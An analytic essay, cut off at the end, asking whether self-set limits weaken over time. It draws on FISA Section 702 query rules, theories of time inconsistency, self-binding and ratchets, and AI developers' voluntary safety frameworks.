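# Do Rules That Can Be Changed From Inside Erode Limits on Surveillance and Powerful Technologies?

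## What makes a limit binding, and how a rule can change

Governments and companies often write their own limits. An intelligence agency drafts the procedures that govern whose messages its analysts may read. An AI company publishes a document setting out which model abilities it would treat as dangerous and what it would do if a model had them. In both cases, the party subject to the rule helps write, interpret or enforce it. People disagree about whether such rules tend to weaken over time, partly because they use the word "limit" for things that vary widely in how hard they are to change.

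For example, the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, a surveillance law Congress passed in 2024, requires FBI employees to get approval from an FBI supervisor or attorney before searching a certain store of intercepted communications for an American's name, phone number or email address.

The store exists because of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies make American phone, email and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net. The agencies may not target Americans, but they also collect the messages Americans exchange with targeted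 foreigners. An analyst can then search for those Americans' messages, which is called a *query*.

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, in 1978 to rule on the government's surveillance requests. The court works mostly in secret. Under Section 702, it reviews procedures rather than individual targets. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and running queries. The judge either approves them for up to a year or orders the government to fix them. This yearly approval, called the *certification*, authorizes collection.

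Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but existing orders stay in force until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court approved the latest yearly certification in March 2026, so collection can continue, and the rules on queries still apply, until about 17 March 2027.

### Five ways the rule can weaken

The most visible way to change a rule is *amendment*, in which somebody with the authority changes the text. An amendment can be a *loosening*, which lets the restricted party do more, or a *tightening*, which lets it do less. Congress could loosen the approval requirement by striking it or widening its exceptions. The latest attempt would have tightened it. *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, from the newsletter Banner and Backbone, reports that on 29 April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191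 for a bill that would, among other things, have moved approvals from supervisors to FBI attorneys. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up.

A rule can also change through *reinterpretation*, while its wording stays the same. FISA defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve raw communications. The FBI had a filter tool that let agents reviewing a foreign target's communications choose from a list of the target's contacts and read those people's messages. The FBI did not treat choosing a name as a query, so it did not apply the rules on queries. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the tool plainly met the statutory definition. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, gives a milder account: officials did not at first see choosing a name as a separate query, and the Justice Department later concluded that it was one. Whichever account is right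 about motive, agents could for a time read an American's messages without the approval the statute appears to require.

The same episode also shows reinterpretation working in the other direction, making the statute's definition cover more without changing its text. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), relaying the New York Times, reports that a FISA Court judge ruled in March 2026 that narrowing results to an American counts as a query, and that agencies must re-engineer their filter tools. The government is appealing, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which also relies on the Times.

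Some rules include their own exceptions, and using one is called a *waiver*. An FBI employee can run a query without a supervisor's approval if he or she reasonably believes that it could help avert a threat to life or serious bodily harm, so the person who wants to run the search also decides whether the exception applies. Under the same Act, the FISA Court may waive several related requirements, such as yearly training and written justifications, if it finds that the FBI's own procedures should produce similar compliance. The FBI Director may withhold the notice that Congress would otherwise get when the FBI searches for one of its members, if the notice would impede an investigation. So it matters who can grant a waiver. The FBI has to persuade a judge to waive the training and justification requirements, but the Director can decide alone to withhold notice from Congress.

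*Non-enforcement* can make a rule ineffective without anyone deciding to change it. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get a FISA Court order before it opened the results of certain queries whose only purpose was to find evidence of a crime. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) states that by September 2021, more than three years later, the FBI had never asked for such an order, although the Justice Department had reported multiple violations. The court remarked that a report of zero such queries about Americans over three months "strains credulity". The approval rule could also become ineffective if supervisors signed everything and nobody checked their work. Checking takes staff, and the inspector general found that the FBI's internal audit office had consistently had more than a dozen vacant posts.

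A rule's effect can also change through *drift*, when the world changes and the rule does not. The approval rule covers only queries of one particular store of data. If the government buys similar information from a data broker, the rule does not require approval. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that in November 2026 more than two dozen advocacy groups wrote to congressional leaders that AI tools make it cheaper and easier to analyse Americans' data at scale. This is a campaigners' argument, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible, because a rule built around one person typing one name restricts less when software can sift everything. Congress did anticipate one version of the problem. The FBI had a "batch job" function that ran many search terms in one action, and agents once used it to search for over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.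 The 2024 Act requires an attorney's approval for batch jobs and adds the words "or successor tool" so that the rule would still apply if the software were renamed.

Some of this vocabulary comes from political scientists who study slow institutional change. Jacob Hacker wrote about *drift* in social programmes that protect people less as the risks people face change. Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney also describe *layering*, which means adding new rules on top of old ones, and *conversion*, which means using an existing rule for a new purpose. The 2024 approval rule is a layer on a 2008 law. Conversion often happens through reinterpretation.

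### Three questions about any limit

A *binding limit* is a restriction that the restricted party cannot escape without bearing a burden that someone else imposes. How binding a limit is depends on who can change it, what a change requires in time, votes and publicity, and who can enforce it.

The approval rule is really two rules, one in the statute and one set by the FBI. The statute allows either a supervisor or an attorney to approve. Immediately after the Act passed, FBI leadership adopted a stricter rule that allowed only attorneys to do so. It later considered letting some supervisors approve as well, but the FBI told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that it had decided against the change for now and that the option remained open. The inspector general recommended studying the risks before any such change. Ignoring that recommendation would look bad, but the recommendation cannot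 block the change.

The part about supervisors is fairly binding on the FBI, because the FBI would need Congress to remove it. The part about attorneys is an *internally changeable rule*, one that the party it restricts can amend, reinterpret, waive or switch off without outside consent. It is also *self-binding*, an attempt by an actor to restrict its own later choices. Outsiders can easily confuse the two parts. The government's fact sheet, *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, lists attorney approval among the things that the Act "requires", so anyone who relied on it would mistake the FBI's choice for a requirement of the statute.

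Some limits are more binding than others, and how binding a limit is also depends on whom one counts as the restricted party. In 2021 the Justice Department's leaders made the FBI reconfigure its search systems. This was an order from above for the FBI, but an internal decision for the executive branch as a whole, and the department's next leaders could undo it. Statutes are not the most binding limits either. Section 702 lapsed because Congress failed to act, and a limit with an expiry date can end in the same way, without anyone voting against it.

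A rule that is hard to amend can still be weak if nobody outside can act on a breach. Justice Department lawyers must report violations of the query rules to the FISA Court, which can refuse to approve the next set of procedures. Ordinary courts sometimes rule on these queries as well. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes a federal district court's holding that the Constitution requires a warrant for a query that uses an American's identifiers. A warrant requirement is much stricter than requiring a supervisor's signature, but in November 2026 civil society groups were still asking Congress to impose one.

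### Where limits sit

American limits on surveillance come mainly from four sources. The first is statute. The second is the executive directive, such as the *executive order*, which is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, and the same President or a later one can revoke it. Directives can also substitute for statutes. In June 2026 two Senate committee chairs asked the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap that Section 702 would leave.

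A limit can also be set in software. Until 2021, the FBI's search systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, and some agents searched it without knowing. Engineers reversed the default, so agents now have to opt in. The last of the four places to set a limit is secret oversight, which here means the FISA Court and its yearly review.

AI developers add a fifth. A *frontier AI model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A *safety framework* is a developer's published statement of which AI capabilities are dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) classes these developers' voluntary commitments as self-governance and notes that they are the mechanism actually in use for the most capable systems.

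| Place | Who can change it | Cost in time, votes and publicity | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the President; the calendar, if the law has an expiry date | Often months or years; majorities in both chambers; public votes | Courts, and auditors with access |
| Executive directive | The issuing official, a superior or a successor | Potentially days; no vote; the text may be classified | Superiors inside the executive branch |
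| Software | Whoever runs the system, unless a statute fixes the setting | Engineering time; no vote; often no notice | The system, by blocking the action; auditors with logs |
| Secret oversight | The government proposes, a judge approves | A yearly review; no vote; publication months later, if at all | The FISA Court, largely on what the Justice Department reports |
| Safety framework | The developer | An internal decision; no outside vote; publicity if people notice | The developer, unless a law or contract gives an outsider a claim |

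The cells describe the usual case, and a single limit can fall in several rows at once. Officials introduced the opt-in setting by ordering a software change, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 2024. This didn't change what the setting did on an agent's screen, but it made the setting much harder to reverse.

Of the things that make a rule hard to change, publicity varies most. In June 2026 Wyden (2026), a senator who has long criticised the programme, told his colleagues that the FISA Court's opinion of 17 March described serious abuses. The opinion was still secret, and the Senate was about to vote on Section 702. Senators could read a classified letter about it, but their voters could not. The text of safety frameworks is public, and the risk is a *silent revision*, meaning a material change that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. Rost, following the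 political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into information about conduct, a body that can demand a justification, and power to impose consequences. A published framework helps with the information but does not by itself create the body or the power.

### Three claims that people run together

"Internal rules erode" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

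The weakest claim is that such rules change. A single example establishes it, and the query rules alone supply plenty.

A stronger claim is that these rules loosen on balance. Testing it requires counting tightenings too, and the answer depends on which restrictions one counts. The changes to the query rules count against the claim, since nearly all those the inspector general lists between 2019 and 2024 are tightenings. But in the same period Congress also authorized the agencies to use Section 702 against the international drug trade, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff-written *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). This gave the government a new reason to collect data, even as agents faced stricter rules for searching it. The strongest version of the claim describes a *ratchet*, in which loosenings last while tightenings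 are reversed or never come. Showing a ratchet requires a record long enough to see what happened to the tightenings.

Counts of behaviour cannot settle this either. The same staff report shows FBI queries about Americans falling from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. The staff attribute the fall partly to the reforms, but they also mention audit fatigue and agents' fear for their careers. The counts also leave out anything the FBI did not regard as a query, which for part of that period included searches with the filter tool.

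The third claim is that rules loosen *because* the restricted party controls them. This claim matters most for AI developers and is the hardest to prove. A terrorist attack, a new technology or the discovery that a rule was a mistake could loosen a statute as well as an internal memo. A good test would compare rules that the restricted party controls with similar rules that it does not, under the same pressures. That comparison would still be flawed, because outsiders may let an organisation police itself where they care least about the result. The attorney-only policy counts somewhat against the claim, because the FBI controlled that rule and made it stricter than the law demanded. But the FBI did so after years of rebukes from a court and with Congress watching, so its control over the rule was not the only influence on its choice.

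## The case that self-set limits loosen

The argument that internally changeable rules weaken over time is mostly an argument about incentives, and it does not need anyone to act in bad faith. It has four premises:

1. The party that a rule restricts will sometimes gain by loosening it.
2. That party can loosen the rule cheaply.
3. The people who lose by the change are scattered, or do not know about it.
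4. Loosenings last longer than tightenings.

If all of these premises hold, a self-set limit should weaken over the years even if everyone who works under it is honest. Without the premise about how long changes last, the rule would loosen at times but somebody would tighten it again, so it would stay around the same level. The argument therefore depends most on the premise about duration, which also has the least evidence.

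### Why an honest promise can fail

A party can make a promise sincerely and still break it. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. A plan that is best when somebody makes it can stop being best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nobody's goals have changed. Economists now call this *time inconsistency*.

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. A government does not want people to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and nobody would need the dams. But people can see that once the houses exist, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. They build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. The government does what is best in the circumstances at every stage, yet it ends up with houses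 on the flood plain and the cost of protecting them. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause. The announcement was useful because it could influence where people built, and by the time the government has to act on it, they have already built.

A promise by an AI developer can have the same structure. Suppose a developer promises to pause if one of its models reaches a stated danger threshold, which makes customers and regulators trust it more straight away. Later, a model reaches the threshold. The developer would lose 8 units of value by pausing, through lost revenue and lost ground to competitors, and 3 by breaking the promise, through damage to its reputation. It has already benefited from the earlier trust, so it compares only these two losses and breaks the promise. If an outsider can impose a penalty of 6, the developer would lose 9 by breaking the promise,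 so it pauses.

| Situation | Cost of pausing | Cost of breaking the promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside penalty | 8 | 3 | The developer breaks the promise |
| A certain penalty of 6 | 8 | 3 + 6 = 9 | The developer pauses |
| A penalty of 6 with a 50% chance | 8 | 3 + 3 = 6 | The developer breaks the promise |

The penalty has to be likely as well as large. With these numbers, the developer keeps its promise only if it believes the chance of the penalty is above five in six, so a penalty does little to deter a developer that can loosen the rule without anyone noticing.

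A developer might even want somebody to threaten it with the penalty. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10. Outsiders who can work out that the developer would break its promise will not trust it, so without the penalty it gains nothing by promising. With the penalty, it gains 10, loses 8 by pausing and comes out 2 ahead. But a developer would want the penalty for this reason only if outsiders are hard to fool. If they are gullible, it does better without the penalty, because it can take the 10, break the promise, lose 3 and keep 7.

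The numbers are invented, and other numbers would give other results. A company whose customers buy mainly on trust might lose far more than 3 by breaking its promise, and a company well ahead of its rivals might lose far less than 8 by pausing. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause, but one case isn't enough to estimate typical losses. In the model, a promise is at greatest risk when the company would lose the most by keeping it. For a promise about dangerous AI, this is likely to be when the most capable models are also the most profitable.

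### What it takes to bind oneself

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that are slow and difficult to change. They suggested that Congress could legislate rules for taxes and the money supply that would take effect only after two years, so that nobody could adjust them to suit the moment. A rule that a company or agency sets for itself usually has no such delay. Kydland and Prescott also wanted simple rules, so that the public could easily see a deviation. Their proposal made an exception for emergencies, when officials most want to escape a rule.

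The philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster spent decades studying how people can restrict their own future choices. His standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast, plug their own ears and ignore his orders until the ship had passed. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster set conditions for self-binding. The person must set off some causal process in the outside world, and the option they meant to rule out must no longer be available later, so resolving to be strong does not qualify. *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter in his later book, lists devices that go further than a resolution, such as removing an option, making it more expensive or delaying access to it.

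By that standard, many self-set rules are only resolutions. The FBI's attorney-only policy is one example, because the FBI could still choose to let supervisors approve queries.

Ulysses also needed a crew that would refuse his orders. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who thought that sensible kings do something similar when they tell their judges to enforce the law even against the kings' own later commands. This works only if the judges follow the earlier instruction instead of the later one. In a company, the staff who would have to refuse an order usually work for the person giving it.

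By the time of that book, Elster had come to doubt that constitutions are a form of self-binding. Ulysses bound himself, whereas the people who write a constitution mostly bind others, such as their political opponents and later generations. A society also lacks a single part that looks after its long-term interests, which a person arguably has. The same doubt applies to companies. An executive team that adopts a safety rule may restrict its engineers quite effectively without binding itself, because it keeps the power to rewrite the rule.

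The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that a ruler's promise becomes credible when institutions outside the ruler's control can hold the ruler to it. The penalty of 6 serves the same purpose in the example of the AI developer.

Most rules that have no outside enforcer are easy to loosen. But an organisation that can loosen a rule in an afternoon can tighten it just as quickly, and the attorney-only policy was a tightening of this kind. Ease of change explains why a rule moves often, but not why it would keep moving in one direction.

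### Who notices a loosening

Limits may tend to loosen because the people who would resist a loosening do not notice it, or do not care enough about any single step. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law article, argues that this happens with surveillance. Privacy law relies on social norms, so a practice counts as a violation if it departs from what people expect. But people get used to being watched. If the law ignores each small intrusion, the intrusions change what people expect, and the law judges the next one by a lower standard.

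Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, describes a related problem that can occur without anyone's attitudes changing. Busy people reasonably ignore small changes, and those who object risk looking petty or extreme. A series of small changes can then add up to something that the same people would have fought if it had come all at once.

Critics of surveillance technology often call this *function creep*. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications used the term every year, but he could find no paper about the concept itself. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each extension looks minor, but the system ends up doing something different in kind, without the debate that such a change deserves. This definition is narrower than common usage.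 When Congress authorized the use of Section 702 against the international drug trade, it added a new purpose to an existing system, but the change was hardly imperceptible because it was made in a public statute.

An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, criticises Koops and others for treating function creep as an exception. It argues that taking on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people should expect somebody to repurpose them. If that is right, people who are setting a limit should ask at the start what else the system could do, rather than wait for the creep and then complain.

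The premise is strongest where there is secrecy. An American whose messages an FBI agent read through the filter tool had no way of knowing, and so could not object. The premise is weaker where organised groups keep watch. Volokh points out that advocacy groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union alert people to small steps as part of their work, although this can make them look extreme. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule argue that democratic politics is no more likely to fail during an emergency than in normal times, and that courts are less able to correct the failures that do happen then. Their argument has less force where voters cannot learn what has changed.

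AI developers' safety frameworks fall somewhere in between. Researchers and journalists can compare one published version with the next. But the general public would be harmed by an accident, and most of them will never read a safety framework.

### Whether loosenings last

The economist John Quiggin, on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2010), defined a ratchet as a mechanism that is stable at each position, moves one way with a moderate push, and cannot be pushed back without breaking. Robert Higgs made the idea well known as an account of the growth of government in his book *Crisis and Leviathan*. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* summarizes the idea: governments hastily adopt measures in a crisis and call them temporary, the measures become entrenched, and the state is larger after each crisis than before.

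The main objection is still that of Posner and Vermeule (2003), who argue in *Accommodating Emergencies* that ratchet theorists do not identify a mechanism that lets government powers grow but stops them from shrinking. If fear of an attack persuades voters and legislators to accept more surveillance, it is unclear why they would not want their privacy back once the fear has passed. People who expected the new powers to be permanent should also have been more reluctant to grant them. Quiggin accepted a version of this point in the discussion under his post, writing that people who want only a little more should be cautious if there is a ratchet, though he added that this assumes they are rational.

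Posner and Vermeule also think technological and demographic change is a more plausible cause of the American executive's long-run growth in power than a series of emergencies. They add that ratchet theorists overlook trends in the opposite direction, such as the growth of individual rights, and that a change can last because it was a good one. Their later reply to a critic, *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), credits emergencies with the abolition of slavery and the creation of Social Security. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would have given them.

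These authors were writing about constitutions and wars, but their objection is even harder to answer for a company's safety rules. Restoring a limit in a statute requires majorities in both chambers of Congress. A developer that regrets loosening a rule can tighten it again by itself, so something other than the difficulty of amendment would have to keep the rule loose.

Money that somebody has already spent can do this. The Volokh Conspiracy works through a hypothetical proposal to put cameras on street lamps, in which voters choose between no cameras, moderate surveillance and full surveillance. The Volokh Conspiracy divides the voters as follows:

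| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | Full | Moderate | None |
| 26% | None | Moderate | Full |
| 18% | None | Full | Moderate |
| 14% | Moderate | None | Full |

Two votes can lead to full surveillance even when a majority would reject it in a single vote. A proposal to go straight from no cameras to full surveillance fails, because only 42% prefer it. But moderate surveillance beats no cameras with 56%, made up of that 42% and another 14% who prefer moderate, but not full, surveillance to no cameras. Once the cameras are up, full surveillance beats moderate surveillance with 60%, because the 42% are joined by the 18% who thought cameras a waste of money but now want to get some use out of them.

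The example also shows how spending alone can make the change last, without anyone panicking or changing their mind about privacy. In the original rankings, 58% prefer no cameras to full surveillance. But 18 of those 58 points come from people who objected to the price, and taking the cameras down will not bring the money back. Without them, a vote to remove the cameras gets at most 40%. This is the kind of mechanism that Posner and Vermeule said was missing.

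New users can have a similar effect. Once officials working on drug trafficking could use Section 702, they had a new reason to defend the programme. Volokh gives an example of a first step that changes who has political influence. If gun registration were burdensome enough to put people off buying guns, fewer voters would own guns, and opposition to confiscating them would shrink. For an AI developer, the new users would be the customers who rely on a model it released under a looser rule, and the staff whose budgets depend on the revenue. Tightening the rule afterwards would take something away from them.

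Secrecy can block a reversal too, since people do not campaign to restore a limit they do not know is gone. Sometimes the law itself makes reversal harder. According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Checks, Balances, and Emergencies*, American state legislatures with the power to end a governor's emergency can usually only end all of it. A legislature that objects to one order but thinks the emergency is real has to leave that order in place.

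This is a good reply to the claim that no mechanism exists, but it doesn't fully support the ratchet theory, because most of these mechanisms can also protect tightenings. Undoing the FBI's opt-in setting, for example, would take engineering work. Auditors and lawyers whose job is to enforce a stricter rule have an interest in keeping it. Secrecy can hide tightenings too, although an organisation has an obvious reason to announce them. Whether a looser or stricter rule lasts will depend on where the money and jobs have gone. At a company that earns its revenue by releasing models, more money and jobs will probably depend on releasing them than on holding them back.

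Some loosened limits have also clearly been tightened again. Quiggin himself pointed to Australia, where a 2010 bill removed some of the most objectionable parts of the 2005 anti-terrorism laws. One of his readers objected that the United States had done the same in the 1970s, after the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. The FISA Court dates from that period and still sits almost fifty years later. Other limits from those years did not last as well, and the Justice Department's 2008 guidelines for the FBI loosened the restrictions on its agents.

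### How counting changes can mislead

Counting how many changes loosened a rule and how many tightened it does not show whether the rule is looser overall, because changes differ in size. Suppose an organisation loosens a rule by one step a year for nine years, then tightens it by nine steps in the tenth. Nine of the ten changes loosened the rule, but it is back where it started. If the organisation instead tightened the rule by one step nine times and then loosened it once by twenty, the rule would be eleven steps looser than at the start, even though most of the changes tightened it.

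Comparing only the start and the end can also mislead. In the case that ends where it began, the rule was one step looser in the first year, two in the second, and so on up to nine in the ninth, an average of five steps. The later tightening does not undo whatever happened to people who lived under the looser rule during those years. A fair measure would have to account for the size of each change and how long it lasted.

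Measuring changes to real rules takes judgment. Reasonable people will disagree about whether letting supervisors approve queries is a bigger change than adding a new purpose for surveillance. Someone also has to decide whether a dozen edits in a new version of a safety framework count as one change or twelve. The result also depends on the starting date. A history of American surveillance that begins in September 2001 leaves out the reforms after the Church Committee, which a history beginning in 1970 would include. Silent revisions distort the count more predictably, making loosenings look rarer than they are, because an organisation is more likely to keep quiet about a loosening than about a tightening.

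*Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, a law journal article on the COVID-19 pandemic, shows how hard it is to measure a ratchet even with good data. It reports that regulatory restrictions in American states grew by 0.41% between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72% between 2020 and 2021, and describes this growth as ratcheting. But the pandemic was not over in 2021, and both sides of the debate would expect rules to multiply during an emergency. The two sides disagree about what happens after the emergency, and the data end too early to settle that.

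### Evidence that would settle it

A better test would be to follow each change for a fixed period, perhaps five or ten years, and check whether it was still in force at the end. If the ratchet theory is right, loosenings should survive more often than tightenings of similar size. The theory would gain further support if loosenings stayed in force after the reasons given for them no longer applied, or if attempts at repeal kept failing for reasons researchers could identify, such as equipment already bought or an agency that had come to depend on the power.

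The theory would be doubtful if emergency powers usually expired on schedule, or if tighter limits usually stayed in place after people forgot the scandal that prompted them. Evidence that loosenings and tightenings last about equally long would also count against it, no matter how many loosenings there were.

Without a comparison to similar rules that outsiders control, none of this would show that rules loosen because the restricted party controls them. Such a comparison is difficult, as Rost found when he compared six ways of governing AI. The voluntary commitments of AI developers had the weakest institutional design of the six, but they also covered some of the most capable systems. With so few cases, he could not separate the effect of the design from the effect of the technology.

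The FBI's attorney-only policy is already a small test of the ratchet. If the policy disappears once attention moves elsewhere, while the powers Congress added in 2024 remain, that would be one piece of evidence for the ratchet, and if the policy is still in place in ten years, that would be one piece of evidence against it.

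## The case that internal rules can hold, and that loosening can be correction

Internal rules may hold because an organisation needs lawyers to approve a change and staff to act on it, and some of these people may refuse. The argument from incentives leaves this out by assuming that an organisation can rewrite a rule at will, as one person could. Some loosening may also be welcome, because people often write the first version of a rule before they know how dangerous a technology is, and later learn that the rule is stricter than it needs to be.

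### Lawyers, auditors and careers

In *Power and Constraint* (2012), Jack Goldsmith, a law professor and former senior Justice Department lawyer under President George W. Bush, argued that the presidency became both more powerful and more accountable after September 2001. Presidents claimed broad powers to detain people and conduct surveillance, but congressional committees, government lawyers, courts and the press enforced thousands of legal and political constraints that the public barely saw.

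An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, describes checks inside government. Military and national security lawyers worked long hours to make sure that the President complied with thousands of laws and regulations. Inspectors general, who oversee government agencies from within, investigated military and intelligence activities. A culture of independence that had developed over the previous three decades strengthened these officials' position.

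This could work even if few officials are brave. A surveillance programme needs many people's help, and each of them has something to lose. A lawyer who approves an illegal programme may damage her career, and an inspector general may name the analyst who runs it. A company may gain by breaking a promise, as the AI developer did in the earlier example, but the employee who would have to break it may gain nothing.

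One of Goldsmith's examples is the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects, which the agency's own inspector general, John Helgerson, investigated. A review of the book, the Federation of American Scientists' *Power and Constraint* (2012), quotes Goldsmith's claim that no CIA programme "has ever undergone so much extended or critical scrutiny". The review credits internal and external oversight together with ending the use of torture, but by then CIA officers had tortured people. *An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency*, a law article about the book, accuses Goldsmith of a "thin theory of accountability" and points to the impunity of senior officials. Penalties will do little to deter the people who approve a programme if those people never face them.

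Goldsmith's evidence also mixes internal and external checks. Courts, congressional committees and journalists were examining the same programmes as the lawyers and inspectors general, so it is hard to tell what the insiders would have achieved alone.

The law professor Neal Katyal thought Congress was failing to check the executive branch. *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), a short version of his argument, observes that after September 2001 Congress passed either open-ended laws or no laws at all. In *Internal separation of powers*, Katyal therefore proposed dividing power within the executive branch through agencies with overlapping responsibilities, stronger protection for career civil servants, and a way to settle legal disputes internally. Overlap lets officials in one agency challenge what officials in another tell the President.

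If officials need this kind of protection before they will refuse an order, internal rules will hold only where the protection exists, and the people in charge can often remove it. For example, a company could have its safety and product teams report to different executives, but its chief executive could merge the teams again. Katyal also discusses the objection that protection can cause political entrenchment. Officials whom a president cannot easily remove can obstruct a policy that voters chose as well as a harmful order.

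### Rules that bind until somebody changes them

American courts sometimes make an agency follow its own rules. Under the *Accardi doctrine*, a federal agency must obey its regulations until it changes them.

The name comes from Joseph Accardi, an immigrant who asked the government to suspend his deportation. According to Quimbee's guide for law students, *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, the regulations called for independent decisions at three levels below the Attorney General, the last being the Board of Immigration Appeals. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had prejudged his case by issuing a confidential list of "unsavory characters" that included him. In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court gave him a hearing at which he could try to prove it. The Attorney General could have rewritten the regulations, but while they were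 in force he could not dictate the board's decision.

The hearing did not save Accardi. A district court found that the board's members had reached their own decision, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that finding in 1955. The doctrine helped John Service more. Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed Service, a diplomat, in December 1951. The department's regulations required a decision based on the complete file, and Acheson had not tried to comply, so the Court ruled that the dismissal was invalid. LexPlug's *Vitarelli v. Seaton Case Brief*, another study guide, describes a similar case in which a government employee won his job back, though the government could still dismiss him later if it followed the correct procedure.

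The doctrine makes it harder to weaken a rule by waiving it in a single case or not enforcing it. An agency that wants to depart from a regulation has to amend it first, and people may notice the amendment. But the doctrine does not stop the agency from making the new rule as loose as it likes.

Somebody also has to sue. Accardi and Service knew what had happened to them, but a person whose messages an analyst has read usually does not. Even someone who finds out may be unable to challenge it effectively in court, because the state secrets doctrine protects many intelligence practices, as Peter Shane notes in a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. And the Accardi doctrine applies to federal agencies, so it does not help anyone enforce an AI company's safety framework.

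### Following permissive rules

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is a good test of how much internal rules achieve, because so many people work on enforcing them. Its early record shows what can happen without such rules. Democracy's *Infiltrate the NSA* recounts that for decades the agency collected the contents of most international telegraph messages that originated in the United States. After the Church Committee and other inquiries exposed abuses like this in the 1970s, Congress and the President adopted detailed rules and gave government lawyers much of the enforcement work.

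Schlanger (2014), in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap*, used the term *intelligence legalism* for a system of rules with the status of law, limited court enforcement, and a large role for lawyers. She considered it a useful corrective to the earlier lawlessness. But nearly all the offices she studied worked on compliance, checking whether the NSA could legally do something and hardly ever whether it should.

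*The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, a companion essay in Just Security, estimates that hundreds of people in the intelligence agencies spent all or most of their working days on compliance and oversight. More than a dozen offices did compliance or civil liberties work, but only the two newest and smallest had a role in policy.

This matters because an organisation can follow a permissive rule almost perfectly. Suppose one agency runs 100,000 searches a year and 99.9% of them comply with its rules, while another agency with stricter rules runs 1,000 searches and 90% comply. Each agency breaks its rules 100 times. The first has a much better compliance record but runs a hundred times as many searches.

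Schlanger thinks that compliance work can even hinder stricter rules. It takes attention that officials might otherwise give to costs and benefits, and lawyers' approval of a programme often becomes the justification for running it. Criticism also carries less weight if a programme is legal. When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, declined to call Section 702 surveillance illegal, its report had little effect. Another of her essays, *A Cult of Rules* in Just Security, adds that the FISA Court has sometimes scolded the government for breaking a rule and agreed in the same opinion to relax it. In a passage that Shane quotes on Jotwell, she concludes that so much legal work is more likely to produce "nearly symbolic compliance" than to restrict the executive significantly, especially when a programme matters to the President.

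Some critics think she gave the NSA too much credit. Just Security published one such reply, *The Surveillance State’s Legalism Isn’t About Morals, It’s About Manipulating the Rules*. POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* describes a September 2021 federal watchdog report that found the NSA had continued to break key rules on searching for Americans' communications. A large compliance staff is evidence of effort, but it does not show how often people break the rules.

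Schlanger's main point withstands this criticism because it would hold even if compliance were perfect. Lawyers and auditors can stop an official from breaking a rule but have much less power to stop the organisation from amending it, and lawyers are usually the ones who reinterpret it.

### Rules written before anyone knows the danger

When officials start out cautious, most later changes to their rules should be loosenings. Suppose they face ten new kinds of experiment and cannot tell which are dangerous. They might sensibly restrict all ten. If research later shows that nine are harmless, they will lift those nine restrictions and keep the tenth. Anyone counting the changes would find nine loosenings and no tightenings, which looks like erosion even though the officials did everything right.

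Something like this happened with *recombinant DNA*, a technique for joining DNA from different organisms, for example so that a bacterium can make insulin. In 1973 biologists at a conference worried that somebody might accidentally turn a harmless organism into one that causes a highly infectious disease. They wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, and its panel recommended that scientists postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risk.

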